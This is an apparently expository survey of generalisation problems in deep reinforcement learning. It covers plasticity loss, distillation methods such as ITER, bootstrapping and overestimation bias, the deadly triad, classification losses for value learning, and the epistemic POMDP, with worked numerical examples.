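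Igl and colleagues used a constant learning rate and no batch normalisation, as is common in reinforcement learning, so the effect may differ in size for a classifier trained in the usual way. They also did not try to imitate an agent's data closely. The experiment therefore shows that temporary changes in the training data can do lasting harm, but it does not measure how much of an agent's generalisation gap they cause.

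They propose that the damage comes from *legacy features*, which were useful on the network's early data and which it tends to reuse instead of learning better ones. A feature learned from a small set of images may be too specific to them, yet still work well enough on the full training set for the network to keep it.

If this is right, partly useful early features should do more harm than useless ones. Igl and colleagues trained networks for 700 epochs on data with a fixed share of altered examples, then for 800 epochs on the full, correct data. To measure how useful the early features were, they also retrained only the last layer of each first-stage network on the correct data. Networks that reached a test accuracy of only about 30 per cent in this check had almost useless early features, yet after the full second stage they generalised nearly as well as networks trained on the correct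 data throughout. Those that reached about 60 per cent ended up markedly worse. The recovery of the networks with the least useful features also counts against the simpler explanation that early training leaves too many units inactive.

### Relearning from a teacher

Training a new network on the final data solves the problem of changing data for a classifier, but not for an agent. PPO needs data from a policy close to the one it is updating, and a new network starts by acting more or less at random. Even Q-learning methods, which can reuse older experience, need data fairly close to what their own policy would produce. If the new network gathers its own data, it goes through the same changes again.

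But the old network's outputs on its training data are still good, even if its features are not. Igl and colleagues' method, ITER (Iterated Relearning), uses distillation to transfer those outputs to a new network:

1. Train a policy and a value function with PPO.
2. Create a new network, the student, with the same design and random starting weights. The trained network becomes the teacher.
3. Train the student to reproduce the teacher's action probabilities and values in the states that the teacher visits.
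4. Discard the teacher, continue PPO training with the student, and repeat from step 2.

Copying the teacher's weights would be quicker, but it would copy the poor features too. In step 3 the student instead minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_\pi\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{student}}\big] + \alpha_V\,\big(V_{\text{teacher}}-V_{\text{student}}\big)^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{PG}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}}$$

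averaged over the visited states. The first two terms measure how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's, and their weights α_π and α_V shrink to zero during each round of distillation. The last two are reinforcement learning losses for the policy and the value function. They let the student learn from rewards as well, which limits any drop in performance when it takes over.

Ideally the teacher would stay fixed while the student learns, but this would require extra data. In the main experiments, both networks therefore train on the same batches while the teacher keeps improving. The student's training data still change, though much less than those of an agent that starts from random play.

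Igl and colleagues first tested ITER on Multiroom, where the agent must cross one to four connected rooms and the layout is new in every episode. ITER earned higher returns than PPO alone, and the gap was larger in layouts with more rooms. Igl and colleagues suggest that agents solve these harder layouts later in training, when more harm has accumulated. Training and test layouts came from the same very large set, so the result may partly reflect faster learning.

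Igl and colleagues then measured generalisation on six Procgen games, chosen because PPO had a clear generalisation gap in them, with 500 training levels in each. On average, ITER did better than PPO on unseen levels, and it also improved a second algorithm with stronger regularisation. All the agents already used weight decay, so ITER gave a benefit beyond that of this standard remedy. In Climber, scores rose on the unseen levels but not on the training levels, as expected from the CIFAR-10 experiment. In BigFish, scores rose on both, so better learning may explain part of the gain on unseen levels.

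These gains are weaker evidence about changing data than the CIFAR-10 experiment, because distillation can help for other reasons. A new network trained to copy a classifier of the same design sometimes outperforms it, even if the training data never changed. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) also note that the explanation based on changing data lacks a solid theoretical justification. They study distillation after training has finished, in tasks with a symmetry, such as the simulated arm that can be rotated around its target. They prove a bound on test performance that improves when the outputs of several students are averaged and when the students learn from a wider range of states. In their experiments, such a group of students did significantly better in new environments than the original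 agent.

### Warm starts

Before ITER, researchers had seen a similar effect in supervised learning. A company that receives new data every day would like to use a *warm start*, which means updating yesterday's model instead of training a new one. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) compared networks trained first on a random half of their CIFAR-10 training data and then on all of it with networks trained on all of it from the beginning.

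| Network and training algorithm | Test accuracy, fresh start (%) | Test accuracy, warm start (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, gradient descent | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| ResNet, Adam | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| Three-layer network, Adam | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Logistic regression, gradient descent | 40.5 | 39.6 |

The warm-started ResNets matched the fresh ones on the training data. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers to store features, lost little accuracy from warm-starting. The two halves were random samples of the same images, so only the amount of data changed. A few epochs on the first half were enough to reduce test accuracy. Weight penalties improved accuracy, but not to the level of the fresh networks. Some learning rates and batch sizes did reach that level, but training then took as long as starting from scratch, and the final weights had little in common with the warm-started ones.

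Ash and Adams found a simple compromise called *shrink and perturb*. Before training on the new data, it scales down every weight θ and adds a little random noise p:

$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta + p, \qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

Scaling largely preserves the network's predictions while making them less confident and easier to change. In one set of experiments, it closed the gap, and the network still trained faster than one started from scratch. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), scaling worked well on a large image network but brought only marginal gains on smaller ones.

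### Networks that stop learning

A warm-started network can still fit new data, even if it generalises badly from them. After long training on changing data, a network may also lose the ability to fit new data. Researchers call both problems *loss of plasticity*, though they use the term more often for the second. In *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) define it as the difference between the losses that a previously trained network and a freshly initialised one reach on a new task.

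Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image classification networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task required telling two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and the tasks did not get harder. On early tasks the networks classified up to 88 per cent of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, or worse. In another experiment, a network received the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time and kept training on the old ones. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch, but by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower.

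They also used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk. When they changed the floor's friction every two million steps, the agent adapted worse and worse. With constant friction, its performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. The task stayed the same, so any change in the data came from the agent's own learning. Most of the network's units had become inactive, as in the image experiments.

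A penalty on large weights helped in both settings, and so did *continual backpropagation*, which resets a tiny proportion of little-used units at each step. Dropout and normalisation made the loss of plasticity worse in the supervised experiments.

Unlike Dohare and colleagues, Juliani and Ash tested their agents on held-out levels in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They used a gridworld and CoinRun, and trained PPO agents in ten rounds, starting with 100 levels. Between rounds, they either scrambled the screen in a new way, replaced the levels with 100 new ones, or added 100 new levels to the old ones. They then compared agents that kept their weights between rounds with agents trained from scratch in every round.

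In the gridworld, agents that kept their weights did worse than newly initialised ones after scrambling or replacement, even on their training levels. Replacing the levels hurt performance even though the new ones came from the same generator. When levels accumulated, earlier learning helped somewhat in training, but these agents still generalised worse than newly initialised ones. The warm-start problem therefore also occurs in reinforcement learning. Results in CoinRun were similar.

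Methods that keep the weights close to their initial distribution worked best. They included weight penalties and a gentle form of shrink and perturb, applied after every update. Of two methods developed for Q-learning agents, resetting only the last layer failed, and *plasticity injection*, which adds a new last layer alongside the old one, did worse in the gridworld than no remedy. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within each layer, restored training performance but did not reliably restore generalisation. Combining layer normalisation with gentle shrink and perturb gave the best results overall.

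Juliani and Ash imposed these changes from outside, but in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge the agent causes them itself, because it sees new rooms only as it learns to reach them. Gentle shrink and perturb also raised scores in this game. Klein and colleagues reviewed about 50 methods and likewise found that general regularisation from supervised learning often beats methods designed specifically to preserve plasticity.

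### Possible causes

Researchers have not yet agreed on an explanation for loss of plasticity. Large weights and inactive units often accompany it, but Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues write in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that its causal mechanisms remain unclear. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two mechanisms from theory and offers a remedy for one of them, the weakening of the gradients that drive learning.

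Another proposal concerns the size of the learning steps. As a network's weights grow during training, an update of a given size changes its behaviour less. For training algorithms such as Adam, the *effective learning rate* is roughly

$$\tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

where η is the nominal learning rate and ‖θ‖ the overall size of the weights. If the effective rate is too low, the network can fit new data without replacing its old features. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, therefore held the size of the weights constant and raised the learning rate again when new data arrived. On CIFAR-10, networks that had started with 10 or 50 per cent of the images then generalised as well as those that had all of them from the beginning. The low, constant learning rate in Igl and colleagues' experiment may therefore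 have contributed to the lasting damage they found.

The same treatment was harder to apply to agents. In Atari games, repeatedly raising the learning rate helped some agents but made others unstable, especially those that made many updates for each step of play. Lyle and colleagues got more consistent gains by raising it periodically for the first 40 million frames and then keeping it low. They measured scores on the games the agents trained on, so these gains are not evidence of better play on unseen levels.

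How suddenly the data change also matters. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, trained a network on handwritten digits that were given new random labels in each task. Its training accuracy fell from 100 per cent to chance within 50 tasks. Accuracy stayed almost perfect when they blended each set of labels into the next in steps of 2 per cent, but steps of 50 per cent only partly prevented the fall. Tests with sudden changes may therefore exaggerate the problem for agents, whose data often change gradually. Gradual change can also do harm, however, since Igl and colleagues spread their alterations over 1,000 epochs and the ant's performance collapsed on an unchanging floor.

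Long training alone may reduce a network's ability to learn. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn. At intervals, they measured how quickly a copy of each model learned Vietnamese, which was not among the eight. Every model eventually became slower to learn it. The decline began later in larger models, and the fitted trend implies that doubling the number of parameters delays it by a factor of about 1.8.

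They then trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of the eight languages, and these declined too. On the constant mixture, the largest of the three trained on 475 billion tokens (pieces of text) before it became slower to learn Vietnamese than at its first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. The effects were small, but they make it harder to blame the ant's collapse entirely on changing data, because the ant also trained for a long time.

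Reinforcement learning shares loss of plasticity and the harm from early data with other machine learning, since both appear in networks that receive no rewards and take no actions. They are harder to avoid in reinforcement learning because an agent changes its own data even in a fixed environment, and it cannot wait for the data to settle and then train a new network from scratch. ITER overcomes the second obstacle with distillation, but has to do this while the agent continues to train.

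The supervised experiments do not reproduce one source of change, the bootstrapped targets. Igl and colleagues used wrong labels to imitate errors in a value function, but those errors did not depend on the network's own predictions. An agent's errors do, so they can compound. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three simulated movement tasks with noise added to their observations or actions. Resetting all the networks every 200,000 steps helped on the two harder tasks, and its overall advantage grew with the noise in the observations. But in the most difficult conditions, the main cause of failure was runaway value estimates rather than a gradual loss of plasticity.

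## Learning values from the network's own predictions

With bootstrapping, errors in a network's predictions become part of its next targets. This can slow learning or make it unstable, and may also make the network generalise worse.

### One update in numbers

Suppose the agent in the maze moves from one cell to the next without reaching the goal, so the reward is 0. The network values the first cell at 0.50 and the second at 0.80. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, the temporal-difference (TD) update changes the first value to

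$$0.50 + 0.1\,[\,0 + 0.99 \times 0.80 - 0.50\,] = 0.529$$

The quantity in brackets, 0.292, is the TD error. If the network had valued the second cell at 0.20, the same move in the same maze would have lowered the first cell's value to 0.470.

The alternative, Monte Carlo learning, is to wait until the episode ends and use the return the agent actually received. If the agent reached the goal on its tenth move from the first cell, that return was 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, and the value rises to 0.541 whatever the network predicts for the second cell. For a fixed policy, this is ordinary supervised regression, with cells as inputs and observed returns as labels.

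Observed returns have the disadvantage of depending on every chance event up to the end of the episode. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes TD estimates as biased but often less variable, and TD learning as more data-efficient in practice. Many algorithms compromise by adding up the rewards of several moves before using a prediction.

### Sharp differences come first

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the order in which a value function learns its different parts. They began with a fixed policy π and values stored in a table. Let P^π be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Multiplying a set of values by P^π gives, for each state, the average value of the state that follows. An eigenvector v of this matrix is a pattern of values for which that average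 is a constant multiple λ of the value in the current state:

$$P^{\pi} v = \lambda v$$

If λ is close to 1, the pattern hardly changes from one state to the next. If λ is negative, it tends to change sign with every move. When the eigenvectors form a complete set with real eigenvalues, any error in the value function is a sum of such patterns. Under TD learning, the error e_i along pattern i then shrinks with training time t as

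$$e_i(t) = e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda_i)}\, e_i(0)$$

With observed returns, every part of the error shrinks as e^{−t}. The table compares the two for γ = 0.99.

| Pattern | λ | Rate with TD learning | Time to halve the error | Rate with observed returns | Time to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.99 | 0.02 | 35 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Sharply varying | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |

TD learning therefore corrects the sharply varying error about 75 times as fast as the smooth one, because its updates depend mainly on the difference between the errors of neighbouring states. If every prediction is 0.2 too low, the target is 0.198 too low and the TD error is only 0.002, so the shared error shrinks slowly. If one state's value is 0.2 too low and the next state's is 0.2 too high, the TD error is 0.398.

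Under supervised learning, neural networks usually fit broad patterns first and exceptions later. In TD learning, however, the early targets contain the sharp differences but little of the broad pattern. Lyle and colleagues argue that the network responds by learning features that separate neighbouring states, which amounts to memorising them. To illustrate this, they trained networks on rapidly varying functions and then on the value function of Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must climb a hill. The networks made poor predictions for states between the training states. This resembles the effect of legacy features, which Igl and colleagues proposed for classifiers.

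The exact formula applies only to a table, which cannot generalise. The conclusion about neural networks depends on further approximations and on experiments.

### Measuring memorisation

A network can generalise only if training on one state changes its predictions for others, an effect called *interference*. But interference can also make bootstrapping unstable, because updating the prediction for one state may also shift the prediction used as the target for that update.

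Lyle and colleagues measured interference by *update rank*. For each sampled transition, they made one training step from the same starting weights and recorded how the network's predictions changed in all the sampled states. These changes form a matrix with one row per training step. The update rank is approximately the rank of this matrix, or the number of independent patterns of change in it, and a high value indicates memorisation. A lookup table changes only the entry it is trained on, so n transitions give a rank of n. A network with a single weight changes all its predictions in the same proportions every time, which gives a rank of 1.

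In Atari games with frequent rewards, DQN agents started with a low update rank, but within about five million frames their updates began to resemble those of a lookup table. The rank stayed low in agents trained without rewards, which fits the theory because these agents had no sharp differences in value to learn.

They then compared policy and value networks in Procgen, using PPO and DAAC (described below), which keeps the two networks separate. Early in training, the separate value network had the highest update rank in every game and the policy networks had the lowest. But the policy networks later overtook it, so training a policy directly may only delay memorisation.

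The comparison also does not isolate the effect of bootstrapping. Lyle and colleagues attribute the value network's high rank to TD learning, but according to the DAAC paper, this network learns from observed returns. If so, the rank may be high because values are harder to predict than actions.

*Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) compared TD and supervised learning more closely by including regression tasks such as predicting observed returns. It found that TD learning easily led to low interference and poor generalisation, whereas supervised learning seemed to have the opposite effect. Bootstrapping itself reduced interference.

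If early TD targets cause poor generalisation, a new network trained on the finished agent's outputs should generalise better. On Atari, Lyle and colleagues found that these distilled networks changed their chosen action less often when noise was added to the screen. In Procgen, distilling PPO policies clearly improved scores on unseen levels in five games, including BigFish and Climber, but made less difference in others. Distillation also gives the new network more stable data, so these gains cannot be attributed solely to removing bootstrapping.

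TD learning may add to a generalisation gap, but Mediratta and colleagues' cloned policies had a large gap without it.

### Values need details that actions do not

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) identified a different way that learning values can harm a policy. It compared two levels of Ninja, a Procgen platform game with a reward of 10 at the goal. Both levels open with the same arrangement of platform and bombs, but the first has a black background and the second a blue one. The correct action in both is to move right. A PPO agent finished the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the opening screens would be worth about 7.9 and 6.1.

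The agent cannot see how long a level is, so it can predict the value of each level accurately only by recognising the level, for instance by its background. PPO agents normally use one network for both the policy and the value function, so features that identify a training level can also influence the choice of action.

Raileanu and Fergus found signs that agents do learn such features. The values predicted by an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly during an episode, as they would if the agent had learned to predict how many steps remained. An agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this pattern and generalised better, though its value predictions were less accurate. This correlation is weak evidence that such features harm generalisation, because training on more levels makes memorisation harder and also improves generalisation for other reasons.

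The obvious solution is to use separate networks, but earlier researchers had found that this badly damaged learning. The training signal for the policy is sparse and noisy, and a policy network depends on the value predictions to learn useful features from the screen. Raileanu and Fergus therefore gave the policy network a different quantity to predict. Their algorithm, Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC), trains a separate value network on observed returns and trains the policy network to maximise

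$$J_{\text{DAAC}} = J_{\pi} + \alpha_s S_{\pi} - \alpha_a L_A$$

Here J_π is PPO's usual objective, S_π is a bonus for keeping the policy random, and L_A is the squared error in predicting the advantage, with α_s and α_a setting the weights. Because advantages are relative to the policy's average action, they depend less on how many steps remain. A second version, IDAAC, also trains the policy network's features so that another network cannot predict from them which of two screens came first in an episode.

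The table gives Procgen scores after training on 200 levels, with PPO's score set to 100 separately for training and unseen levels. Phasic policy gradient (PPG) also uses separate policy and value networks, but periodically trains the policy network to predict values.

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| DrAC with automatic choice of alterations | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
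| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did better than DAAC on the training levels but worse on unseen ones, as one would expect if learning values makes the policy network overfit. Two variants of DAAC, tested on four games, also support this explanation. One kept the networks separate but had the policy network predict values instead of advantages, and the other predicted advantages but used a single network for everything. Both did worse than DAAC on unseen levels. IDAAC's additional gain is much smaller than the spread of about six points between runs.

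This problem arises even when the value targets are observed returns, so it does not depend on bootstrapping. A supervised network that had to output both the correct move and the number of moves remaining would face the same conflict. The conflict matters more in reinforcement learning because many algorithms need a value function to train the policy. Raileanu and Fergus expect their method to help most where the agent sees only part of a level and levels vary in length. They acknowledge having no firm theoretical argument for why advantages generalise better.

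### Choosing the best of several noisy estimates

Q-learning algorithms such as DQN bootstrap from the action that looks best in the next state s′:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s',a)$$

Suppose that all four moves from a cell are worth exactly 0.80, and that the network's estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the four is on average 0.06 too high. In general, for m equally good actions and errors between −ε and ε, the average overestimate is

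$$\varepsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

With the 15 actions in Procgen, it would be almost 0.09.

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that the errors do not have to be random. They fitted a polynomial to the values of each of ten actions, using the exact true values at a sample of states. There was no noise and no bootstrapping, yet the highest of the ten estimates was too high almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched the samples perfectly but made larger errors between them, which increased the overestimation.

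The bias therefore comes from selecting the highest estimate. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) notes that it is known more generally as the "optimizer's curse". It would also affect a company that funds whichever project has the highest forecast profit. Bootstrapping makes it worse by passing the overestimate back to earlier states. If all values were too high by the same amount, the agent would still choose the same actions, but in practice the errors differ between states and actions.

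van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated values in all 49 Atari games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the overestimates grew. Their remedy uses DQN's *target network*, an older copy of the main network that stays fixed for thousands of steps so that the targets do not move with every update. In Double DQN, the main network, with weights θ, selects the next action, and the target network, with weights θ⁻, evaluates it:

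$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a} Q(s',a;\theta);\, \theta^{-}\big)$$

When one of Double DQN's networks overestimates an action's value, the other is less likely to overestimate it as much. The median score over the 49 games was 93.5 for DQN and 114.7 for Double DQN, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester 100. When the agents started from positions in an expert's games, DQN scored 47.5 and Double DQN 88.4. Correcting the overestimates therefore also helped agents cope with unfamiliar positions, at least within the same game.

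The target network is a copy of the main network, so the two still make similar errors. Nagarajan and colleagues reduced the overestimation further by training two sets of Q-values, each evaluating the actions the other selects. Their agents beat Double DQN in 47 of 57 Atari games.

### When values grow out of control

Overestimates usually have a limit, but value estimates can also grow indefinitely. This can happen when training combines bootstrapping, function approximation (a model whose weights affect many states at once) and off-policy learning (training on states in different proportions from those the policy being evaluated would visit). Researchers call this combination the *deadly triad*.

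van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain it with a standard example. State 1 leads to state 2 and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The model has a single weight w and predicts w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. If training updates only state 1, the target is γ · 2w, and the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

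With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098. If w starts at 1, it exceeds 11,000 after 100 updates. Each update moves the prediction for state 1 towards that for state 2, but it also moves the prediction for state 2 further away.

Removing any one of the three ingredients removes the instability. If the targets are observed returns, they are all zero and w shrinks. If the values are stored in a table, updating state 1 does not change the value of state 2. If training is on-policy, the agent also updates state 2 often enough to bring w back down. The instability is RL-specific in the terms of the first section, because it disappears without bootstrapping.

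To find out how often value estimates diverge in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games. No reward exceeded 1 in size and the discount factor γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Estimates passed this limit in 61 per cent of runs with ordinary Q-learning, often reaching more than a million. But they usually came back down, and none grew without bound. The table gives the percentage of Q-learning runs that passed the limit as each ingredient varied.

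| Ingredient | Weaker form | Stronger form |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 21 (after ten steps) | 94 (after one step) |
| Off-policy data | 52 (even sampling of past experience) | 77 (strong preference for surprising experience) |

Larger networks also passed the limit more often, in 67 per cent of runs against 53 per cent for small ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a more flexible network could treat states more separately. The rate was about 10 per cent at every network size with double Q-learning. Agents with unrealistic values generally scored worse, though the best scores came from the larger networks.

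Target networks slow the growth in the two-state example but do not stop it. In *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) proved that several algorithms that could otherwise diverge will converge if they combine a target network with a penalty on large weights. Their proofs cover only linear models. The target network was designed for bootstrapping, and the weight penalty is a standard regulariser from supervised learning.

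Diverging value estimates are a failure to learn, so they don't necessarily widen the generalisation gap. An agent that never learns its training levels can do equally badly on new ones.

### Turning regression into classification

In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) tried to stabilise value learning with classification, another tool from supervised learning. Researchers usually train value functions by regression, which minimises the squared difference from a target number, but very large networks have been most successful at classification. Farebrother and colleagues divided the range of possible values into bins and trained the network to predict a probability for each bin. The predicted value is the average of the bins' values, weighted by these probabilities.

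Their best method, HL-Gauss, spreads each target over neighbouring bins in the shape of a bell curve. With bins 0.1 wide and their usual amount of spreading, the target of 0.792 from the maze example becomes a probability of about 0.49 for the bin around 0.8, 0.26 for 0.7 and 0.20 for 0.9, and the rest lies further out. The network then learns to predict these probabilities by minimising the cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers.

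Changing the loss from regression to classification produced large gains, even though the targets still contain the network's own predictions. It raised peak performance by 67 per cent in a set of simulated robot tasks. When a single agent learned 63 variants of the Atari game Asteroids, making the network deeper than 18 layers significantly harmed performance with regression but slightly improved it with classification.

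Farebrother and colleagues then tested why classification helped. Predicting probabilities while keeping the squared error brought no benefit, so the cross-entropy loss was essential. HL-Gauss and regression performed about equally well in Atari games without sticky actions, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from coping with random outcomes. In another test, they learned values from a fixed recording. Most of the advantage of classification disappeared when they used the next recorded action in place of the one with the highest estimated value.

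That last test removed the changing policy and the maximum over actions but kept bootstrapping, so classification seems to help mainly with moving and noisy targets, and less with bootstrapping itself. Most of the scores also come from games or tasks that the agents trained on, and they do not show that classification narrows the gap on unseen levels.

Classification has nonetheless become common. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as widely adopted for off-policy value learning, and *Start Classifying* (2026) uses HL-Gauss in PPO for language models.

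### Larger value networks

Larger networks usually perform better in supervised learning, but larger value networks have often performed worse than smaller ones. In *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), value networks with 33 and 139 million parameters did much worse than smaller ones on simulated movement tasks, and some designs collapsed completely. Dynamic sparse training, which uses only some of the network's connections and changes which ones during training, improved performance most reliably. Better designs alone did not solve the problem.

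*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) combines several remedies, using the cross-entropy loss to train a regularised network with shortcut connections between layers. Its value networks perform better as they grow, both on single tasks and on many tasks at once. *TQL* (2026) reports that transformers, the networks behind language models, failed at value learning because their attention collapsed as they grew. Attention is the mechanism that weighs the parts of the input against each other. Preventing the collapse of attention allowed larger transformers to perform better.

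In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why larger networks can help. They measured the TD error both on the experience used for training and on held-out experience from the same source. Larger batches lowered the training error for networks of every size, but in small networks they often raised the held-out error. Large networks could use much larger batches before their held-out error rose.

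This resembles ordinary overfitting, except that the larger networks had lower errors on both sets. A network that memorises too much should do worse as it gets bigger. Fu and colleagues suspected that the targets were the cause. A small network cannot treat all states separately, so fitting the target for one state changes its predictions for other states, and those predictions are used to compute the next targets.

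To test this, they trained a second, "passive" value network by supervised regression on the main network's targets. The passive network did not affect the targets or the agent's behaviour. When a small main network produced the targets, the passive network had a high held-out error even if it was much larger. When a large main network produced them, smaller passive networks could match the targets quite well. Enlarging the main network therefore helped much more than enlarging the passive one.

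Training was supervised in every case, so the difference comes largely from the quality of the targets that bootstrapping supplies. But the held-out experience came from the same tasks as the training data, so the experiment does not measure how well these value networks would do on new levels.

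## Acting when the new environment is uncertain

Memorised levels, shifting data and bootstrapped targets all affect what a network learns. Ghosh and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning has another problem, which would remain even if the network learned everything it could from its training levels. An agent cannot learn everything about a new level from a finite set of training levels, so it will sometimes be wrong, and a policy that is perfect on the training levels may have no way to recover from its mistakes.

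### Guessing until right

Their main example is a game built from labelled images. The agent sees a picture and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent must guess again for the same picture. The picture determines the label, so nothing relevant is hidden, and an agent that knew every label would name the right one at once, without needing memory or randomness.

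Now suppose that the agent meets a new picture. Given its training pictures, the most it can conclude is that the picture shows a coat with probability 0.7, a shirt with probability 0.2 and a dress with probability 0.1. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. If the agent says "coat" and keeps saying it, it is either right immediately or wrong for ever, and being wrong for ever costs 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Its expected return is

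$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times (-10) = -3$$

An agent that works by elimination says "coat", then "shirt", then "dress". Its expected return is

$$0.2 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times (-1 - 0.9) = -0.39$$

Both agents make the same first guess, so they are equally accurate. The agent that repeats its guess would have to be right first time on about 96 per cent of such pictures, instead of 70 per cent, to match the agent that rules out wrong guesses.

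Elimination requires memory. An agent without memory sees the same picture at every step and cannot tell which labels it has already tried, so it can avoid endless repetition only by guessing at random. If it guesses label y with probability π(y), it needs 1/π(y) guesses on average when y is correct. Without discounting, its expected return is therefore

$$J(\pi) = 1 - \sum_y \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

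where p(y) is the probability that y is the right label. The return is highest when each π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y), which here means guessing "coat" 52 per cent of the time, "shirt" 28 per cent and "dress" 20 per cent. This earns about −1.56, while elimination earns −0.4 without discounting. Guessing each label with its own probability earns −2, no better than choosing among the three labels evenly.

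If the game ended after one guess, the best policy would be to name the most likely label, as in ordinary classification. This holds whether that label has a probability of 0.4 or 0.99, so a classifier can give the best answer without considering how uncertain it is, whereas an agent that gets more than one try has to take that into account.

Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN on this game with 10,000 small pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. On new pictures, the agent repeated its wrong guesses. Poor exploration could not explain this, because they had put every possible guess for every training picture into its replay buffer beforehand. Two alternatives did as well as DQN on the training pictures and better on new ones. One kept DQN's first guess and then guessed at random, and the other tried the labels in the order that an ordinary image classifier ranked them.

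### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues describe the general problem starting from the evidence D, which is everything the agent could have learned in training. Many possible environments M fit this evidence equally well and differ only on levels the agent has not seen. In the guessing game, each possible environment is a different way of labelling the new pictures. Given a prior belief about what environments are like, the evidence determines a probability P(M|D) for each one.

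They then define an imaginary problem, the *epistemic POMDP*. Each episode begins with a random draw of an environment M from P(M|D). The agent acts in M until the episode ends, but nobody tells it which environment it is in. The full state is the pair (M, s), of which the agent observes only s. The problem is therefore partially observable, even if the agent can see the whole state of the real task. The expected return of a policy π in this imaginary problem is

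$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M|D)}\,[J_M(\pi)]$$

If the prior is correct, J_po is the policy's expected return in the real test. The policy with the highest J_po is called *Bayes-optimal*, and no other policy can be expected to generalise better from the same evidence.

The best policy for a POMDP generally needs memory, because earlier events in the episode carry information about what is hidden. Without memory, the best policy may need to be random, as in the guessing game. Standard reinforcement learning instead treats the training levels as an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs no memory.

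A policy that is optimal in every training environment may not be the best one in a new environment. For example, a robot zookeeper that must find the otters can either look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so reading the map is the optimal policy in all of them. But it may misread the map in a new zoo, and if it does so more than 5 per cent of the time, looking through the windows is better.

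The best policy can even depend on actions that are wrong in every possible environment. Suppose that two environments, A and B, are equally likely. Waiting always pays 0. Lever 1 pays 1 in A and −2 in B, and lever 2 does the reverse. With γ = 0.9 and no end to the episode, the returns are:

| Policy | Return in A | Return in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull lever 1 | 10 | −20 | −5 |
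| Always wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pull lever 1 once, then keep to the lever that pays | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |

Waiting is the best an agent without memory can do, although an agent that knew which environment it was in would never wait. An agent with memory can identify the environment from one risky pull, which raises the average return to 8.5.

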